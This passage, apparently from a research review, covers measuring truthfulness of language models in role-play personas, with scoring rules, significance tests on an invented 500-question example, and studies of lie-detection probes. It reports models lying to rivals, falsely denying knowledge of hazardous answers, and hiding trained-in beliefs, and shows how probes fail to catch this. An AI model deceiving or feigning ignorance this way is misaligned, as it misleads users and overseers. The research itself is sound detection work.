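| Default belief (von Klinski and colleagues) | A lie |
| Belief while in the role | A lie only if the model still believes otherwise |

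Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use the last standard. It is closest to the everyday meaning of lying, but it requires knowing what the model believes while it is in role, which nobody can observe directly.

A test of accuracy can record the astronomer's statement as false and in character without deciding whether it was a lie. Asking the model about the statement afterwards helps only a little in deciding that. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements in a way that removed the pressure to lie, its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. GPT-4o could evidently tell that many of its statements were false, but an honest actor could also tell which of their lines were false after a play.

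MASK can also miss falsehoods because it checks only one proposition per example. In one case, a model playing a church's chatbot had to answer a visitor's question about rodents. The model admitted that the staff knew about a pest problem, so MASK counted it as honest, but the model also made up several reassuring details, including a professional pest control company. A model in a role has to improvise a lot, so a test of role-play should check the whole reply.

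### One set of answers, several scores

In a hypothetical test, a researcher asks a model the same 500 questions twice, once without a persona and once with a prompt that assigns it an anti-factual role.

| | Right in the role | Not right in the role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the role | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Not right without the role | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 340 | 160 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, a framing effect of −12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain a change like this. It uses only the questions whose result changed, where b is the number of right answers lost and c is the number gained:

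χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (80 − 20)² / (80 + 20) = 36

If the role made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for a value of 36. The 95% interval for the drop is roughly 8 to 16 points.

McNemar's test does not distinguish between the kinds of answers that replaced the right ones. Suppose the 80 lost right answers were replaced by 45 in-character falsehoods, 15 abstentions and 20 ordinary errors. The 20 ordinary errors offset the 20 gains, so McNemar's statistic for those 40 questions is (20 − 20)² / 40 = 0. The net loss of 60 right answers therefore equals the number of in-character falsehoods plus abstentions.

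Equal scores with and without the role don't prove that the role left the model's recall intact, because it could have harmed recall on 20 questions and helped it on 20 others. To check, the researcher could ask the questions without the role a second time. If about 20 answers switch from right to wrong and about 20 from wrong to right between those two runs, the changes seen with the role are probably ordinary variation too.

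We can't tell from the 45 in-character falsehoods, or from a simulated child's mistakes, whether the model still had the right answers. The test therefore also needs questions about topics on which the character has no unusual beliefs, like the general factual questions that Lampinen and colleagues asked after the chakra conversation.

The size of the effect depends on the scoring rule. The next table assumes that there were no abstentions beyond the 15 and that the 80 answers that were wrong both times are ordinary errors.

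| Scoring rule | Without the role | In the role | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions count as wrong | 80.0% | 68.0% | −12.0 points |
| Abstentions are left out | 80.0% | 70.1% | −9.9 points |
| Abstentions count as truthful, as in TruthfulQA | 80.0% | 71.0% | −9.0 points |
| In-character falsehoods count as correct, abstentions as wrong | 80.0% | 77.0% | −3.0 points |
| Both count as correct | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 points |

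If the model consistently gave the 400 right answers under neutral prompts, a comparison like MASK's would count at least 65 lies, including the 45 in-character falsehoods and the 20 ordinary errors. The ordinary errors would count because they contradict the model's neutral answers, just as the deliberate falsehoods do.

### Can a lie detector replace the answer key?

Answer keys take work to write, and for some questions nobody has one. A probe that could detect from a model's activations whether the model's own statement was true would let researchers find in-character falsehoods without a key. Sturgeon and colleagues tested their truth probe mostly on statements that users supplied. In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues released a dataset of 8,916 answers that models had written.

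The dataset contains 1,486 questions, each matched to one of 15 anti-factual personas. Five personas are present-day people with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Five come from fictional worlds, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered every question once as the default assistant and once in the role. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and falsely in the role. The dataset can therefore test lie detectors, but it can't show how often a role leads to false answers.

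The probe scores use the same scale as Ying and colleagues, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks true and false answers backwards. On Llama, most existing probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

But every true answer came with the assistant's prompt and every false one with a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. To remove this clue, the researchers put the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. The table shows the results for five probes on Llama, with further tests in the last three columns.

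| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
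| Plain facts and forced opposite answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With a shared persona prompt, three of the existing probes fell below chance, including two in the table. When both answers followed the assistant's prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, so pasting in an answer that the model had not written for that prompt was not the main cause of the drop.

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned to detect things that usually accompany truth. They built a test for each of three, in which the true answer lacks the property and the false answer has it:

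- *Likelihood* is how probable the model finds an answer. The model plays a game that awards points for wrong answers, until it expects the next answer to be wrong as well.
- *Persona belief* is agreement with the character. The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but that her reply may agree or disagree with that view.
- *Compliance* is obedience to the prompt. The instructions ask for a number in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", the right answer to 7 + 6 in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", the wrong answer in the right brackets.

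The existing probes did worst on the compliance test. On Llama, all but one scored below chance on it, and the exception ranked false answers above true ones on the persona belief test and when each answer kept its own prompt. This result helps explain why probes fail under a shared persona prompt, where only the false answer follows the role.

The researchers then trained the probe in the last row of the table. Its examples include plain facts about cities and translations, and questions the model was told to always answer "No", such as whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labelled "Yes" as true and "No" as false even though "No" obeys the instruction, so the probe could not succeed by detecting obedience. Adding such questions on the original topics alone raised the score under a shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.975.

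The perfect scores on the three extra tests are less impressive than they look, because the researchers designed the training data to remove the clues those tests target. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. Under a shared persona prompt, the same method scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. Fictional characters were the hardest, and on Gemma 3 it scored only 0.693 for the wizard.

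Other misleading clues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three extra tests but scored 0.171 under a shared persona prompt. The dataset has only single questions with no earlier conversation. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe in a similar way, on opposite-day examples, and its readings on chakras still reversed after a long role-play about chakras.

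### What a failed probe does and does not show

If a probe fails while a model plays a role, it is tempting to conclude that the role has changed the model's beliefs. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why this doesn't follow. In the experiment, the prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. With a rival, they are always opposite, which gives

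score for the expected answer = 1 − score for the true answer

A probe that scores near 0 at detecting the truth is nearly perfect at detecting the expected answer. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it always lied to a rival about a secret value. A probe trained only on conversations with an ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival. A second probe, trained on both kinds, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the secret value. But because the prompt stated that value, the second probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt, which is much easier than recovering a fact the model learned in training. The second probe was also trained on about twice as many examples.

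A probe that is accurate on honest answers can still fail on other answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes trained on examples from different versions of the system prompt were both perfectly accurate on new ally conversations, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

Both studies therefore support training a probe on examples where the truth and the expected answer differ. Somebody must already know the true answers to those examples, which limits how far a probe can replace an answer key. Von Klinski and colleagues handle this by using simple facts, which works only if the probe transfers to questions without a key.

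Abstentions cause a different problem, because a false "I don't know" can use the same words as an honest one. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions they had shown they could answer. They built one detector by comparing activations in roles that falsely deny knowledge with activations in honest roles. On Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 88% of the 139 lies, nearly all of them false denials, but also 95% of the honest denials, so it was mostly detecting the wording of a denial.

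They then built a "knowledge direction" by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. The table shows how well this direction separated false from honest denials with the same or nearly the same wording. The last column gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceed.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
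|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction worked on Llama and Mistral, barely on Qwen and not on Gemma, where the researchers had only 34 false denials. The false and honest denials also answered different questions, so part of the difference between them may come from the subject matter. Such a method might one day help tell whether a model playing Darwin is hiding its knowledge of DNA or lacks it, but it is not yet accurate enough.

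These scores measure how well a probe ranks answers, but a test has to decide whether each answer is a lie, which requires a cut-off. A probe can rank well and still have a useless cut-off. One probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained on Llama scored 0.936 at ranking the same 139 lies but caught none of them at the benchmark's standard cut-off. When they set the cut-off to flag 1% of honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any model.

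Detectors also do worse when training, rather than a prompt, has taught the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. One model used feminine grammar when it translated the user's words into French but denied knowing the user's gender. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers. For detectors that used activations or word probabilities, the median score fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on these models. A model that read the models' written reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because they had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

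For now, a probe can supplement an answer key but not replace it. A researcher could test the probe on questions with known answers while the model plays the same role, then use it to choose which of the model's other answers a person should check.

### What a test report should state

A report should print the whole prompt, because other instructions can accompany the role, as the instruction to abstain did in the professor prompt. It should also say where the prompt appeared and what came before it, and include any description of the person asking, because such descriptions can make a model decline questions it would otherwise answer. The comparison without the role should use the same questions, settings and instructions about format and abstaining, so that only the role differs.

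Researchers should state whether they compared each answer with established facts, the character's beliefs, or the model's own answer under a neutral prompt. If they call an answer a lie, they should explain how they established what the model believed and whether anyone could have been misled. If a model scored the answers, people should check a sample of the scores, including some for answers that attribute a claim to a character or a story.

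Researchers should count abstentions separately and report the main result both with and without them. A probe's score means little unless they also report the probe's training examples, its classification threshold, and its result when true and false answers share the same persona prompt.

For the invented test of 500 questions, the main entries would fit in a short table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
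| Framing | Full persona prompt, placed in the system prompt, with no earlier conversation |
| Standard | Established facts, with a separate label for false answers that fit the role |
| Changed answers | 80 right answers lost, 20 gained |
| Losses by type | 45 in-character falsehoods, 15 abstentions, 20 ordinary errors |
| Framing effect | −12.0 points with abstentions counted as wrong, −9.9 with them left out |
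| Ordinary variation | Number of answers that changed when the plain questions were repeated |
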